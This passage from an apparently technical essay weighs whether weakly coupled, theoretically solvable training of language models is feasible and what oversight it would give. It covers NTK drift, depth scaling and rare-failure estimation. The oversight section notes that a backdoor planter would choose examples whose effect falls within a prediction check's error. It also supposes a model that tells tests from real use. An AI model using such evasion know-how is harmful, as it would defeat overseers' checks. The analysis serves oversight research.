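The rise in sharpness is evidence that the kernel changes during training. For a linearized network with squared-error loss, the sharpness equals the largest eigenvalue of the kernel table K, up to a constant. K is fixed in such a network, so the sharpness can't change. In a real network, this relationship holds approximately once the errors are small. If the sharpness rises from 2 to 20 in training, the largest eigenvalue has grown about tenfold, which is too large a change to treat as a small correction.

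At the edge, third-order terms in the loss decide what happens next. We can see how with a toy loss, ½sw², in which the curvature s is itself a parameter. This makes the loss cubic in its two parameters, s and w, and gradient descent lowers s by ηw²/2 at each step. Start with η = 0.1, s = 21 and w = 1:

| Step | Size of w | Curvature s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 21.00 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 20.73 |
| 8 | 1.77 | 20.24 |
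| 10 | 1.82 | 19.92 |

The swings grow at first, but they push the curvature down. After ten steps the curvature is below 20 and the swings begin to shrink. If s had stayed fixed at 21, w would have reached 2.59 by then and would keep growing forever. Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee named this kind of effect self-stabilization in 2022. Roberts and Yaida's expansion contains third derivatives of the output, but it treats them as small adjustments to training that would be stable without them.

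Developers usually train language models with versions of the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step and adds momentum, an average over recent steps. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the corresponding threshold for the rescaled sharpness as

(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ is the strength of the momentum. At a common value of 0.9, the threshold is 19 times higher than without momentum. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising even after the rescaled one has settled.

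These results apply mainly to training on the full dataset or very large batches. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes a counterpart for smaller batches, in which reducing the batch size can make a quadratic approximation of the loss diverge.

### What pretraining runs show about curvature

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these effects in more than 100 pretraining runs of GPT-style models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At over 3,000 checkpoints, the researchers replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at a range of learning rates. A model is at the edge of stability if the simulation stays bounded at the actual learning rate but explodes at a slightly higher one.

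Many checkpoints were at the edge, but the edge disappeared when batches were small or when the learning rate had fallen far enough, as it does near the end of a typical run. In one set of runs, the edge covered much of training at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 but less of it at 256. Runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04, about ten times the highest rate at which the approximation stayed stable, ended with a higher loss. Developers can therefore train away from the edge, at least at this scale.

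In every run, Cai and colleagues also found directions in which the loss curves downward. Along these directions, the quadratic approximation diverges at any learning rate, even though real training stays stable. They had to cancel out this effect before they could look for the edge of stability.

Negative curvature bears directly on the weak claim. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, never curves downward as a function of the model's outputs. If those outputs were linear in the parameters, the loss could not curve downward in the parameters either. The negative curvature must therefore come from the outputs' second derivatives with respect to the parameters, which are zero in a frozen-kernel network.

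At any one moment the effect is modest. After the warm-up at the start of training, the negative curvature was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature, and a weakly coupled network can have second derivatives of that size. But the effect compounds. If plain gradient descent is at the edge of stability, with ηλ = 2 in the sharpest direction, and the negative curvature is a twentieth as large, each step multiplies a displacement along the negatively curved direction by 1.1. After 100 steps, the approximation predicts a displacement almost 14,000 times the original. An expansion around the random starting weights has to stay accurate for the whole run, which is much longer than 100 steps.

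### How much the kernel moves

The most direct test of weak coupling is to record the NTK during training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues did this in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) for several networks that classify small photographs, including a 20-layer ResNet. The kernel changed rapidly during the first two or three passes through the data. Within three or four passes, a network linearized around its current weights performed about three times better than one linearized around its initial weights.

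They also copied a network partway through training and trained the copies on the same data in different random orders. Copies made after the first two or three passes through the data ended up in the same low-loss region. Copies made earlier ended up in different regions, so the order of the data in those first passes affects the result.

After the early phase, the kernel kept changing steadily. Linearizing the network after 15% to 45% of training was enough to match full training's performance. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that a vision transformer's kernel was even more stable late in training. On ten fixed inputs, the kernel changed sharply for about 50 passes and looked the same from pass 219 to pass 799.

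Roberts and Yaida expand around the random starting kernel, so a kernel that settles late in training, after it has changed, doesn't support their theory. Late stability favors linearizing a partly trained network, as in the proposals for near-linear fine-tuning. Similarly, in Atanasov and colleagues' polynomial experiments, kernel regression with the final NTK reproduced the test error of both lazy and rich networks. But researchers have to train the network before they can measure its final kernel.

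The length of training also matters, because a network that is weakly coupled early on may not stay that way. When Nikolaou and colleagues trained networks of various widths on handwritten digits, the trace of the kernel kept rising. After an initial phase, each tenfold drop in the training loss added about the same amount to the trace. The number of directions that dominate the kernel mostly fell during training.

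The same experiments contain the best evidence for the weak claim. With a standard initialization, feature learning faded as the networks became wider, and the largest width at which it still occurred was less than a tenth of the width of a typical language model. Taken at face value, this would put large language models well inside the kernel regime.

However, Nikolaou and colleagues widened their networks but trained them on a small, fixed dataset. Their other experiments show that the kernel changes more with more data, so the width at which feature learning fades probably rises with the amount of data. A language model is more than ten times wider than their threshold, but it also sees many millions of times more data than an image network trained on a small fraction of a standard dataset. The result gives reason to be wary of standard initializations at large width, but it is weak evidence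 about models trained on trillions of tokens.

Wang and colleagues measured nearly constant kernel patterns during fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning is closer to what the weak claim describes. But those models had already learned their features in pretraining, so this is not evidence that pretraining is weakly coupled.

### One network, several mechanisms

Vaintrob and Greenspan object to asking which regime a real model is in, and their objection applies here too. The regimes describe infinitely wide networks. A finite network provably falls into one of them only if it is enormously wide compared with its training data, and no real model is that wide. Only individual mechanisms within a real model resemble the kernel picture or the mean-field one.

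Roberts and Yaida's coupling, L/n, is defined for any network without taking an infinite limit, but it is a single number for the whole network, and an overseer cares about particular behaviors. Suppose 99% of a kernel's total size comes from directions that never change and 1% from a direction that grows tenfold. The total then rises by only 9%, and someone who measured only the total would call the network weakly coupled. If the growing direction belongs to a new ability, the corrections for that ability are large, and the overseer needs them to be small.

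The weak claim probably holds for the shape of large models, but probably not for their pretraining. A small L/n isn't enough to establish weak coupling in a network that has narrow attention heads and trains for a long time on far more examples than it has neurons in a layer. The case against the claim is still indirect, because the kernel measurements come from small image networks and the curvature measurements from language models with under a billion parameters. A developer could test the claim properly by recording the NTK on a few hundred inputs, starting at the first step of a large pretraining run, and comparing its changes with those predicted by Roberts and Yaida's equations. Until someone does, a developer who wants a weakly coupled language model should assume that it has to be trained differently from today's.

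## What tractable training costs in capability

To keep a language model weakly coupled, its developer would have to use a parameterization that limits how much the hidden layers change during training, and keep the depth well below the width. Researchers have measured how each restriction affects performance, though seldom because they wanted solvable training. Limiting depth reduces performance only a little, while limiting feature learning reduces it substantially on images. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of limiting feature learning in a large language model.

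### Early comparisons with exact kernels

Researchers can compute the predictions of an infinite-width kernel exactly and compare them with those of an ordinary network. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues did this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. On CIFAR-10, the exact kernel classified about 77% of the test images correctly, roughly 6 percentage points below the corresponding trained network. A year later, Jaehoon Lee and colleagues found that kernels performed better than finite-width fully connected networks but worse than finite-width convolutional ones.

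Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the results of this period as mixed. They argue that comparing methods at a single dataset size is unreliable because more data or different settings can change which one performs better, so they measured how quickly the error falls as the training set grows.

### How fast the error falls with data

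For their main task, Vyas and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in small computer-generated images, using training sets of 500 to 64,000 images. They compared it with two kernels, one from an infinitely wide version of the network and one from the actual network at its random starting weights. All three used the NTK parameterization and the same optimizer settings. They then repeated the comparison on photographs of house numbers, classifying digits as odd or even.

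On both tasks, the test error fell roughly as P^(−β), where P is the number of training images:

| Learner | β, dogs and horses | β, odd and even digits | Extra data needed to halve the error on dogs and horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 0.28 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 0.22 | 26 times |
| Kernel at the starting weights | 0.185 | 0.19 | 42 times |

The accuracy lost by freezing the features therefore varies with the amount of training data. If the network and the infinite-width kernel have the same error at some training set size, the kernel would make about 1.5 times as many errors as the network with 100 times more data, and about 2.4 times as many with 10,000 times more.

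On small sets of dog and horse images, the infinite-width kernel did at least as well as the network. On the digits, the network did better even with little data, perhaps because the kernel's inductive bias suits that task poorly, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* would suggest.

Vyas and colleagues trained a network on 64,000 images, froze its kernel at the end of training, and used that kernel to learn from training sets of different sizes. The kernel was better than one taken after 16,000 images, but its scaling exponent β was only 0.097. Features that a network has already learned can improve a kernel, but the frozen kernel still gains less from additional data than the network does. Linearizing a model after pretraining will therefore probably sacrifice more capability as the amount of fine-tuning data grows.

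### A network that left the range of the expansion

A defender of weak coupling could argue that the winning network is an example of it. The network had finite width and used the NTK parameterization, which Roberts and Yaida recommend. Its advantage over the kernels shows that such networks learn features, as Roberts and Yaida said.

The results on width also agree with the account of Roberts and Yaida, who expect an intermediate L/n to be best. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it toward that of the infinite-width kernel, so an intermediate width was best. The rise was clearer on the digits, where the researchers could test widths of up to 4,096.

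The expansion did not describe the successful network. Vyas and colleagues trained a model containing the linear and quadratic terms of the network's Taylor series around its starting weights, but the model's error still fell more slowly with data than the network's. They conclude that theories based on such expansions may not explain how practical networks perform.

Roberts and Yaida's formula also requires third derivatives, so this does not fully test it, and a model with a cubic term might have done better. But a correction is supposed to be small, and here the network's advantage kept growing with data. The number of training examples was also much larger than the network's width, a case Roberts and Yaida's calculations do not cover.

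The learning rate also had a large effect. Tripling it raised the network's β from 0.307 to 0.333. Dividing it by ten lowered β to 0.262, and dividing it by a thousand lowered β to 0.204, about the same as the kernel's. A small learning rate makes training easier to analyze, but in this experiment it removed most of what the network gained by learning features. The effect may depend on the task, because the network still outperformed both kernels at very low rates on an artificial task where the label was the product of two of 30 noisy inputs.

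### Turning feature learning up and down

Comparing a network with its kernel tests only the two ends of the range of feature learning strength. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) explored the values in between by varying γ₀, which sets this strength in Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations, from 0.00001 to 100,000, where 1 is ordinary muP. They searched for a suitable learning rate at each value, because the comparison is fair only if the learning rate changes with γ₀. In the lazy range, for example, dividing γ₀ by 10 means dividing the learning rate by 100.

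The experiments covered perceptrons, convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. The networks saw fresh images at each step, much as language models see mostly new text. In the lazy range, the loss fell along a different and less favorable power law than in the rich range. Accuracy rose with γ₀ and then leveled off. Networks with γ₀ above 1 usually matched or slightly beat those at 1 if they trained long enough.

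In very rich networks, the loss stays flat for a long time before it drops, and with too little compute it never drops. The richest setting is therefore not always the best for a given compute budget.

Lazier training can also perform better when a network trains on the same data many times. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier experiments of this kind, including some by Leonardo Petrini and colleagues, in which strong feature learning worsened performance. Atanasov's group chose fresh data partly to avoid overfitting from repetition. Developers of language models seldom repeat the full training set, so they could not count on this advantage of lazier training in pretraining.

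Lazy training is at a severe disadvantage on some reasoning tasks. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained networks to judge whether two symbols are the same. With enough different training symbols, rich networks reached the best accuracy any method could achieve on new ones. Lazier networks needed many more symbols, and in the lazy limit, the theory's upper bound on the number needed grows with the square of the input dimension. The rich networks formed an internal representation of sameness, whereas the lazy ones relied on statistical associations between particular symbols.

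### The closest measurement for language models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 turns up no comparison of lazy and rich training at language-model scale. Vision transformers are the closest architecture to language models here. Atanasov and colleagues believe they were the first to see transformers reach the lazy limit on large datasets, so a developer can at least train a transformer lazily.

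Part of the difficulty is technical. Researchers usually vary laziness as Chizat and colleagues did, by multiplying the model's output by a constant and adjusting the learning rate to match. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) points out that this adjustment does not keep training comparable under adaptive optimizers such as Adam, the standard choice for language models.

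The best available substitute comes from Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, who studied how to scale deep transformers. A developer can shrink each block's contribution to the residual signal as the number of blocks grows:

h_next = h + L^(−a) F(h)

Here h is the signal, F is the block, L is the depth and a is an exponent. Scaling down the blocks' outputs too little makes deep networks unstable. The choice between a = 1/2 and a = 1 determines whether the blocks stay nonlinear in their own weights.

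A block with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why. Take F(h) = w₂w₁h, with h and both weights about 1. For the whole network to learn at a steady pace, each block should change the signal by about 1/L, so each weight has to move by about L^(a−1). The change in the block's output then has a linear part, of order 1/L, and a part containing the product of the two movements, of order L^(a−2). With 100 layers, that gives:

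| Exponent a | Movement per weight | Linear part | Product part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At a = 1/2, the product part shrinks relative to the linear part as the network gets deeper, so each block becomes lazy. Setting a = 1 prevents this, and Dey and colleagues call that setting, together with matching rules for the optimizer, CompleteP.

They compared the two with ordinary muP, which does not shrink the blocks, in language models with 1.5 billion parameters (not counting the word embeddings). The loss, measured in nats, is the average over a text of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A rise of 0.1 nats means this probability is typically about 10% lower.

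| Parameterization | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| CompleteP (a = 1) | 2.286 | 2.330 |
| muP | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| a = 1/2 | 2.326 | 2.417 |

The partly lazy models were 0.040 nats worse than CompleteP at the better shape and 0.087 nats worse at the deeper one. On multiple-choice and other language tests, they scored an average of 0.9 and 4.2 percentage points lower, respectively. In models with 300 million parameters, trained on ten times as much text per parameter, the gaps were 0.012 and 0.037 nats.

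Laziness is probably only part of the reason. Dey and colleagues tuned their settings on a two-layer model and used them for the deep ones, but only CompleteP keeps the best settings constant as depth grows. The models with a = 1/2 were therefore less well tuned as well as lazier. muP models are also mistuned at depth but aren't lazy, and their loss was 0.016 and 0.056 nats higher than CompleteP's.

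The image results suggest that a solvable model would lose more performance than even the full gap. At a = 1/2, each block is nearly linear in its own weights, but the blocks' small changes add up, so the hidden representations still change a great deal and the model remains strongly coupled. Making it weakly coupled, and therefore solvable, would require restricting feature learning much further.

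### The case that transformers are too deep

The restriction on shape may not reduce capability much, because good language models may not need to be deep and narrow. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reports training 30 transformers, ranging from tens of millions to about 7 billion parameters, and concludes that today's models have too many layers for their width.

At a width of 512, their 24-layer model had 25% more parameters than their 16-layer one, but its loss was 0.033 nats higher. At the largest scale, a model with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 reached a loss of 2.417 nats, compared with 2.298 for one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They attribute this gap of 0.12 nats to gradients that shrink as they propagate back to the early layers, and shrink sooner in narrow networks.

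They say that as compute C grows, the best depth grows only as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34. A developer with ten times the compute would then make the model about 1.3 times deeper and 2.2 times wider.

If this is right, weak coupling needs no sacrifice in shape, because the best models have a low L/n anyway. But the study has several weaknesses:

- Every run in the main comparison used the same learning rate, and the only check on that choice was at 16 layers.
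- Each model had a single random seed. At width 512, the 32-layer model did better than the 24-layer one, by 0.027 nats, so differences of this size may be noise.
- The losses come from training rather than from held-out text. This matters less than usual, since no model saw the same text twice.
- The authors did not rescale the blocks as depth grew, so the deep models may have trained under poor conditions.
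- The deep 7-billion-parameter model appears in one place with 6.38 billion parameters and in another with 7.08 billion and a different width.
- The log for the 7-billion-parameter runs records about 67,000 steps. At the stated batch size that comes to 18 billion tokens, not the 140 billion reported.

The growth rates have even less support. Fahim and Karim derived them in an appendix from the exponents of an earlier scaling study, rather than fitting them to the 30 models, and left out the penalty for excess depth. Without that penalty, their formula for the loss depends only on the total number of parameters, so it gives the same loss for all models of a given size, whatever their shape. Their derivation also gives about 0.28 for both exponents, not 0.12 and 0.34.

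Their measurements do not show the predicted trend either. The best shape they tried had an L/n of 0.013 at 1 billion parameters, 0.016 at 3 billion and 0.008 at 7 billion, where they tried only two shapes. Their practical rule, which caps depth at about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width, would allow about 19 layers for the best 3-billion-parameter model, which had 40.

### Deep models with a fairer chance

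Dey and colleagues argue that studies of model shape have put deep models at a disadvantage by training them with settings that suit shallow ones, and their comparison supports this. Going from 32 layers to 179 raised the loss by 0.084 nats under muP but only 0.044 under CompleteP, so about half of the apparent loss increase from depth came from the parameterization. Models stayed within 1% of the best loss at depth-to-width ratios (L/n) of up to 0.085 with CompleteP, compared with 0.026 with muP.

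Deeper transformers can perform slightly worse even without obvious mistuning. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten transformer designs at about 400 million parameters, in shapes from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640. For each design, the best of several learning rates was the same at every shape. In standard transformers, the loss still rose with depth, from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. The grid of learning rates was coarse, however, so it could have missed smaller tuning errors.

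The researchers found a likely reason by swapping pairs of layers in the trained 32-layer models. In the last three-quarters of a standard transformer, only about 8% of swaps changed the loss by more than 15%. Many of the later layers were making small, similar adjustments, so adding more of them brought little benefit.

Other residual connections change this. With attention residuals, each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers rather than a plain sum. About 46% of exchanges mattered in this design, and the loss fell from 2.751 at 16 layers to 2.718 at 32. With hyper-connections, which carry several parallel signals through the network, the loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699. Both designs continued to improve up to 70 layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections no longer clearly did.

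In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested another design on the same benchmark. Each layer stores its output in a fixed-size memory that later layers can read. At 400 million parameters, moderate depths worked best. At 1.6 billion, the model improved with depth across all three shapes tested (28, 40 and 54 layers) and outperformed the rival designs at each. Three shapes are not many, but the researchers had not tuned the learning rate for their own method, so the comparison did not favor it.

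Published results thus disagree about the sign of the effect as well as its size:

| Study | Model | Change in depth at similar size | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | Standard, 1.1 billion parameters | 24 to 48 layers | +0.018 |
| Fahim and Karim | Standard, 7 billion | 32 to 64 | +0.119 |
| Dey and colleagues | muP, 1.5 billion | 32 to 179 | +0.084 |
| Dey and colleagues | CompleteP, 1.5 billion | 32 to 179 | +0.044 |
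| Wang and colleagues | Standard, 400 million | 16 to 32 | +0.023 |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention residuals, 400 million | 16 to 32 | −0.033 |

The result at 7 billion parameters is an outlier. Doubling the depth hurt performance far more there than at 1.1 billion, and more than a fivefold increase did under muP. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), standard transformers worked best with 24 layers, and going to 64 raised the loss by 0.076 nats at 374 million parameters but by only 0.035 at 778 million. If the penalty shrinks as models grow, a large one at 7 billion parameters is more likely to reflect how that model was trained.

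### What a limit on depth would cost

Weak coupling requires a small depth-to-width ratio, L/n, so a developer gives up whatever capability deep, narrow shapes would have added. For standard transformers this loss is zero, because the best shapes that Dey and colleagues found had an L/n between 0.016 and 0.031, well below the limit of 0.1 that Roberts and Yaida mention.

The newer residual designs do benefit from depth, and developers have begun to use them. Wang and colleagues report that related designs appear in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, two leading Chinese models. But the deepest shape in their main comparison had an L/n of 0.11, so the limit would rule out almost nothing they tested. A developer who wanted a wider margin could use 16 layers instead of 32 and accept a loss about 0.03 nats higher.

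Shallow models also need less computation, memory and time to run. At 400 million parameters, going from the shallowest shape to the deepest raised the computation needed to process a 4,096-token text from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations and more than doubled the memory needed to keep track of the text. Running time on real hardware rose faster than the operation count.

Favoring tractable training also reduces capability in a less obvious way, by restricting which designs a developer can use. Roberts and Yaida analyzed ordinary residual connections, but not connections that mix many earlier layers with learned weights. Until somebody extends the theory, a developer who relies on it has to use the older kind. González-Martínez and colleagues compared their memory design with a standard transformer at 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate for both, and the difference in perplexity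 amounts to about 0.035 nats. This loss would disappear once the theory covered the newer designs, though engineers may have switched to others by then.

### How the coupling changes as models grow

A developer who follows the best shape at every size also changes the coupling, often without meaning to. In Yaida's formula, γ = L/n^(1−s), where s = 0 is the NTK parameterization and s = 1 is muP. Inserting Fahim and Karim's growth rates gives

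γ ∝ C^(0.12 − 0.34(1−s)) = C^(0.34s − 0.22)

At s = 0, the coupling is L/n and falls with compute as C^(−0.22). At larger values of s, it falls more slowly with compute, until it stays constant at s ≈ 0.65. Above that value, it grows with compute.

Because those growth rates are unreliable, it is worth repeating the calculation with the best shapes from Dey and colleagues. These were 16 layers of width 512, 24 of width 1,024 and 32 of width 1,984, over what they give as a 256-fold range of compute. Depth then grows as about C^0.125 and width as C^0.244. L/n falls as C^(−0.12), and the dividing line is at s ≈ 0.49. The table shows what happens to the coupling when compute increases a hundredfold:

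| s | γ multiplied by (Fahim and Karim's rates) | γ multiplied by (Dey and colleagues' shapes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK parameterization) | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| 1 (muP) | 1.74 | 1.78 |

The tradeoff between tractability and capability would tend to worsen with scale in both parameterizations. In the NTK parameterization, larger models become easier to solve but learn fewer features, so lazy training would tend to sacrifice more capability as models grow. In muP, larger models move further from what the expansion can describe.

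The coupling stays constant at s = 0.5, but in the models from Dey and colleagues it is about 0.7 at both ends of the range, which is probably too large for a few correction terms to suffice. Keeping γ at 0.1 with the same shapes would require s to rise from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.24 for the largest.

A developer can also keep the coupling constant at s = 0 by departing from the best shape and adding depth in proportion to width. Starting from 16 layers of width 512, the developer would reach 1.5 billion parameters with about 50 layers of width 1,590, instead of 32 of width 1,984. Under CompleteP, such a shape stays within 1% of the best loss, or about 0.02 nats.

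These figures are rough because Yaida's formula gives only the scaling. The best shapes also come from networks that learn features freely. A weakly coupled network needs depth to learn features, so its best shape may be deeper.

### Whether "marginally" describes either gap

Choosing a tractable network shape sacrifices little capability. The measured differences in loss between shapes are mostly a few hundredths of a nat, and standard transformers do best at a low ratio of depth to width (L/n) anyway. The exception is a gap of 0.12 nats at 7 billion parameters, which favors the wide, shallow models that weak coupling requires.

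In the image experiments, the capability lost by choosing a tractable parameterization is more than marginal. Kernels can match networks on small datasets, but a trained network's error falls faster as data increases, so a gap that looks marginal at one scale may be large at the next. Language models train on so much data that even a small difference in scaling exponents would matter.

Most of this evidence concerns fully lazy training, but the proposal is to keep a little feature learning. A coupling of 0.1 might recover much of the lost performance or hardly any of it, and no experiment on language models has tested this. A sweep like that of Atanasov and colleagues could test it if run on text at several model sizes, with the learning rate retuned each time. If the loss curves at weak and strong coupling ran parallel, weak coupling would require a fixed increase in training. If the curves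 diverged, any fixed estimate of that increase would soon be wrong.

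## What oversight a solvable theory could provide

Suppose a developer accepts the loss of capability and trains a weakly coupled network, so that Roberts and Yaida's formula describes it well. An overseer who has the architecture, the training data and the random starting weights can then calculate several things that bear on safety:

| Output of the theory | Question it could help answer |
|---|---|
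| Expected output on a chosen input | Will the model refuse a request unlike any in its training data? |
| Spread of outputs across random seeds | Would the same recipe, run again, give a model that behaves differently? |
| Influence of each training example | Which examples led to this answer? |
| Gap between predicted and actual output | Did training go as the developer described? |
| Effective features | What in the input does the answer depend on? |

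### Behavior on new inputs

Good behavior in training does not guarantee good behavior afterwards. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk about another mathematical theory of learning, describes how two models can behave identically on all their training data and still behave differently in deployment.

In the kernel regime, two networks with the same kernel and the same starting outputs that agree on the training data also agree on every other input. In the earlier example with two training points labeled 1 and 0, the output on the new input had to be 0.5. A model trained this way could still behave badly in deployment, but an overseer could calculate its output beforehand for any input they thought to check.

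### Tracing an answer to its data

The same case shows two kinds of influence. Changing the second label to 1 raises the output to 1, as before. Leaving out the second training example raises it to 0.75, because the network is then trained only on the first. An overseer investigating a harmful answer might want either number, and the kernel formula gives both without retraining.

Feature learning complicates this because its correction terms multiply the errors of two or three examples together, so the total influence is no longer the sum of the individual influences. An example that is harmless alone may contribute to harm in combination with another.

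Tracing answers to data is also the use that depends least on solvable training. Simon and colleagues count data attribution methods based on the NTK among theory's practical successes so far. These methods treat a trained network as linear around its final weights. They come without a stated error, but they don't require the developer to change how the network learns.

### Detecting hidden training data

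Comparing predictions with actual outputs could reveal that a developer, or an intruder, trained the network on data the overseer never saw. The check works only on inputs that resemble the hidden data, however. In the kernel regime, adding one example z with label y shifts the output on another input x by

[r(x,z) / r(z,z)] × [y − f(z)]

Here f(z) is what the network would output on z if trained without the extra example, and r is the part of the kernel that the other training examples do not account for.

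Suppose r(z,z) is 2, r(x,z) is 0.02, and the hidden label differs from f(z) by 1. The output on z then moves by 1, while the output on x moves by 0.01. If the theory's stated error is 0.05, a check on x can't detect the change, because it falls within that error. Someone planting a backdoor, a harmful response tied to a rare trigger, would look for this kind of example.

### What the effective features leave out

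The effective features are the least useful item in the table. In Roberts and Yaida's account, each one is the slope of the output with respect to a parameter, plus the change in that slope during training. A network therefore has as many effective features as parameters, so a model of GPT-3's size has 175 billion.

The theory also treats all the effective features alike. It does not show some features combining to form others, which is how interpretability researchers usually describe a network's internal computation. If a network distinguished tests from real use, that distinction might be spread across billions of effective features, none of which meant anything alone. Researchers could search for the inputs that most strongly activate a given feature, but they would have to choose which of the 175 billion to study.

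### The size of the calculation

The formula for the end of training needs tables indexed by pairs, triples and groups of four training examples. For a network with one output, the tables have these numbers of entries:

| Training examples | NTK | dNTK | Each ddNTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |

At four bytes per number, the middle row comes to 400 megabytes, 4 terabytes and 40 petabytes. A laptop could hold the first table and solve the kernel equations in under a minute. The third would fill thousands of large disks, even though the dataset is tiny by modern standards. The tables also grow with the number of outputs, because a particular network needs separate entries for each combination of outputs. With ten outputs, each ddNTK is 10,000 times larger, and a language model has tens of thousands of outputs,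 one for each possible next token.

The tables that describe feature learning take a lot of compute to produce. An overseer with only enough compute for the kernel formula would have to ignore feature learning, and the developer would then have little reason to keep it.

The overseer may not need to store the tables. The prediction uses only weighted sums over them, and software can compute how an output's slope changes along a chosen direction without listing every entry. But the weights in those sums depend on how the errors shrink during training, so the overseer would probably end up following training step by step, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

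The calculation is most realistic for a small fine-tuning run, which fits the proposal to pretrain freely and keep only fine-tuning close to linear. With 1,000 examples and one output, each of the largest tables takes about 4 terabytes.

### One network and the average over seeds

Averages over random initializations are the easiest quantities to calculate, because theorists can work them out layer by layer without building a network. But a developer deploys a single network, and the average is only a rough guide to how it behaves. Even at L/n = 0.01, signal strength in a tanh network varies by about 8% between seeds.

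Roberts and Yaida's formula also works for a single initialization, but the developer would have to save the starting weights, and the overseer would have to trust that they were the ones used in training. An overseer who didn't trust the developer could choose the random seed.

A developer could instead deploy several networks and average their outputs. Averaging 20 networks cuts the spread between seeds to less than a quarter, which brings the deployed system closer to the calculated average, but answering each request then takes 20 times as much computation.

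### Rare failures

A calculation that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose a score for how firmly a model refuses dangerous requests averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model complies if the score falls below 0. If the scores follow a bell curve, it complies with about one request in 3.5 million.

Suppose the scores depart slightly from the bell curve, with an excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 0.1 instead of 0. The standard first correction raises the share of scores more than two standard deviations below average by only 2%. But it raises the estimated failure rate to about one in a million, 3.4 times the original estimate. The correction is more than twice as large as the original estimate, so the next correction might change the answer again.

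Roberts and Yaida's distribution over seeds has corrections of this kind, of order L/n. A coupling small enough for the theory to predict typical behavior may therefore be too large for it to predict a one-in-a-million failure. Errors can also concentrate on particular inputs. An average error of 0.001 over a million inputs could mean an error of 1 on a thousand of them and none on the rest, and people trying to misuse a model will look for those thousand.

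Simon and colleagues say the theory they see emerging favors accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds and focuses on coarse statistics of learning. That suits a developer who wants to know how the loss will fall with more data. An overseer worried about catastrophe needs something closer to a worst-case bound, or at least a good estimate of how often the rare cases occur.

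### Estimating behavior without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on that estimate directly. Testing a model on N random inputs gives little information about failures rarer than 1 in N. ARC wants to calculate the failure rate from the model's weights instead, using methods it calls mechanistic. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior.

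ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a first success in May 2026. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random, normally distributed inputs, given its weights. The algorithm calculates the means, variances and some higher-order statistics of each layer's activations in turn, without running the network on any inputs.

Theorists would recognize the statistics in ARC's calculation from Roberts and Yaida's work, which fixes the input and averages over random weights. ARC instead fixes the weights and averages over inputs, so its estimate describes the particular network an auditor has. However, the estimate's accuracy is guaranteed only on average over random weights.

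For a network of width n and fixed depth, the algorithm is about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy, within a certain range of accuracies. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling, though it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimized it for hardware. Its advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as N samples require, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N to within 30%.

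So far this works only for networks with random weights. Training makes specific higher-order statistics important, and the algorithm does not identify which ones to track. Even for random networks, ARC has not matched sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, which is the limit where infinitely large networks in the NTK parameterization learn features.

Weakly coupled networks might be a good next step, because their hidden layers stay statistically close to their random initialization. That would be a new argument for tractable training, but ARC doesn't make it. It plans instead to handle ordinary trained networks by giving the estimator "advice" about their structure.

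ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how much knowing a failure's structure can help. Suppose the failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but an overseer who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total.

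Finding such structure in finished weights may be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights hid an algorithm that way, no later analysis would find it. An overview by a researcher at ARC therefore proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. With that record, an unusual network might look like a typical draw from a more structured random distribution, so an average-case method would work on it.

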